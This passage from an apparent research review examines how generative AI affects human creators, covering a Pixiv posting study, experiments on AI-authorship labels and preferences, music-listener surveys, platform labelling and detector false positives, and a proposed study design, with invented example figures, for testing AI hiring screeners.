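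*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* examines Pixiv, a site for anime and manga art, after the launch of a popular image generator. It follows established artists who didn't adopt AI as their main tool, who were the majority. Illustrators posted significantly less after the launch, while comic artists' posting changed less. Comics need consistent characters and style from panel to panel, which was hard to produce with image generators. A general decline in the site's popularity should have affected both groups, so the difference points to competition from AI.

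Viewers also bookmarked illustrations less after the launch. Bookmarks measure attention, which many artists turn into commissions or subscriptions. The illustrators may therefore have cut back because posting brought them less, much as creators do in the contest model of Yao and colleagues. But they may not have drawn less. Some may have moved to other sites, or kept their work offline so that AI companies couldn't train on it.

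The contrast with books may reflect how closely AI can imitate the work. A buyer who needs a picture of a kettle can use an AI image instead of a photograph, but a reader who follows a novelist wants that person's next book. The studies also count different things. Reimers and Waldfogel found that established authors kept up their output over three years, whereas the Pixiv study covers only artists who didn't adopt AI. If the most productive artists adopted it, those who remained could look worse than artists as a whole.

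*The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* compares American artistic occupations with more and less exposure to LLMs. It finds almost no effect on earnings through 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release, and mixed results for employment. This is an early result, and a measure of exposure to language models may miss the occupations that image generators affect most.

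### How audiences respond to labels

Audiences could slow displacement by choosing human work, but only if they can recognise it. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues tested how much people's choices depend on labels. Three models from 2023 and 2024 rephrased Wikipedia introductions, summarised news articles and wrote persuasive paragraphs. Online workers then compared each AI text with a human one. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels and others saw labels the researchers had secretly swapped. The table shows how often they chose the AI-written text.

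| Task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% |
| Summarising | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% |
| Persuading | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% |

Without labels, the workers slightly preferred the AI text, with *w* between 1.0 and 1.2. Correct labels roughly halved the odds that they would choose it, lowering *w* to between 0.5 and 0.6. When the labels were swapped, they preferred the AI text by at least two to one because they believed a person had written it. Most of the preference therefore depended on who they thought the author was. Readers may have good reasons to value a human author apart from the prose, but the workers were asked which text was clearer or more persuasive, and a label shouldn't change that answer.

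Haverals and Martin later found the same pattern with literary passages, though the labels changed people's choices less. Music listeners express similar views. In a 2026 Ipsos survey for Deezer of 9,000 people in eight countries, 80% wanted labels on AI music. Among streaming users, 41% wanted to filter out fully AI-generated tracks, down from 45% a year earlier. But 61% would listen to such a track at least once out of curiosity, and survey answers may not predict what people play.

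Listeners can't act on these views without help. In a blind test in the 2025 survey, 97% of people failed to tell two AI songs from one human song. Someone who guessed separately about each song would get all three right one time in eight, so the 3% success rate is worse than guessing. Many listeners probably mistook the AI songs for human ones.

### What platforms do with labels

Platforms differ in how much an AI label affects their recommendations. Deezer excludes AI tracks from its recommendations. Cao notes that YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic AI content but says disclosure doesn't limit a video's audience or earnings. Spotify likewise says it doesn't rank music lower for responsibly disclosed AI use. On those two services, labels can affect exposure only through how the audience responds. If viewers skip labelled videos, a recommender that learns from clicks may show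 fewer of them.

Disclosure rules depend on honesty, and producers have a reason not to disclose AI use if a label halves their odds. In the newspaper study, a manual check of 200 articles flagged by the detector found that 94% of the publishers didn't disclose any AI use.

A platform can use a detector instead, but its mistakes will hurt some human producers. Graphite found that Pangram, one of the three detectors it used, wrongly flagged 1.8% of human texts and missed 1.4% of AI texts. At those rates, if 6% of texts are AI-written, more than a fifth of the flagged texts are human. Being flagged can have serious consequences. In October 2026, as Visokay and colleagues recount, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI.

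### A study that could separate the causes

Researchers can't use the field data on supply to separate the effect of AI selectors from the effect of cheaper production. To do that, they need a case where the selector changes but the cost of AI writing doesn't.

Hiring could provide a test of the feedback loop, because employers adopt AI screening at different times while applicants everywhere can use the same chatbots. Researchers would record the AI-written share of applications and of shortlists at each employer, then compare employers that had just adopted AI screening with others that would adopt it later. Better or cheaper chatbots would affect both groups, so their effect would largely cancel out. The figures below are invented to show the calculation.

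| Employers | AI share of applications | AI share of shortlists | *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups at the start | 30% | 30% | 1 |
| Recruiters still screen after a year | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| AI has screened for a year | 55% | 71% | 2 |

In this example, AI screening doubles the odds that an AI-written CV reaches the shortlist, but it has a much smaller effect on the supply of AI-written applications. The odds that an application is AI-written rise 2.33-fold where recruiters screen and 2.85-fold where AI does. On the logarithmic scale used earlier to separate *k* from *w*, AI screening accounts for about a fifth of the growth at the employers that adopted it, and the rest would have happened without it.

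An employer may buy screening software because it is already receiving many AI-written applications, so a correlation between the two doesn't show that the software led applicants to use AI. A software vendor could avoid this problem by introducing its product to employers in a random order. However, applicants send the same CV to many employers, so those who adapt to AI screening at one firm will also change the applications that other firms receive. Comparing firms with and without the software would then understate its effect on the supply of AI-written applications. Introducing the software by city or occupation would reduce this second problem, because fewer applicants would apply to both groups.

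Even a perfect rollout would measure the overall effect of AI screening, not the effect of a preference for AI text. For example, the software may reward lists of skills that AI-written CVs happen to include. Giving some employers a screener corrected for the preference and others the ordinary version would isolate the preference's effect. To find out whether the software favours AI-written CVs more than the applicants' merit justifies, employers would also have to interview a random sample of the applicants it rejected.

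Measuring AI use would also be difficult, because detectors miss lightly edited text and applicants may hide their use of AI. A job site with its own writing tool could record who used it, but not who used a chatbot elsewhere. The study should also follow people who write their own CVs through several hiring rounds, recording their interviews, their pay and whether they eventually start using AI, to show whether these people are displaced as well as their writing.

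The marketplace study by Goldberg and Lam is a useful template, but it examines a change in supply, as do the studies of Amazon and Pixiv. None of the three compares an AI selector with another kind of selector while supply stays the same, so they can't separate the effects of AI selection from those of cheap production.

A selector's effect may be easier to test in music than in hiring. Distributors often send the same track to several streaming services, and Deezer excludes AI tracks from recommendations while Spotify doesn't rank disclosed AI music lower. Researchers could compare how often people play the same AI and human tracks on both services, which would hold supply fixed while varying the selector. They would need Spotify's data, and they would have to remove fraudulent streams and allow for differences between the two audiences. The comparison would measure how Spotify's recommender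 affects exposure, but not whether musicians go on to make less music.
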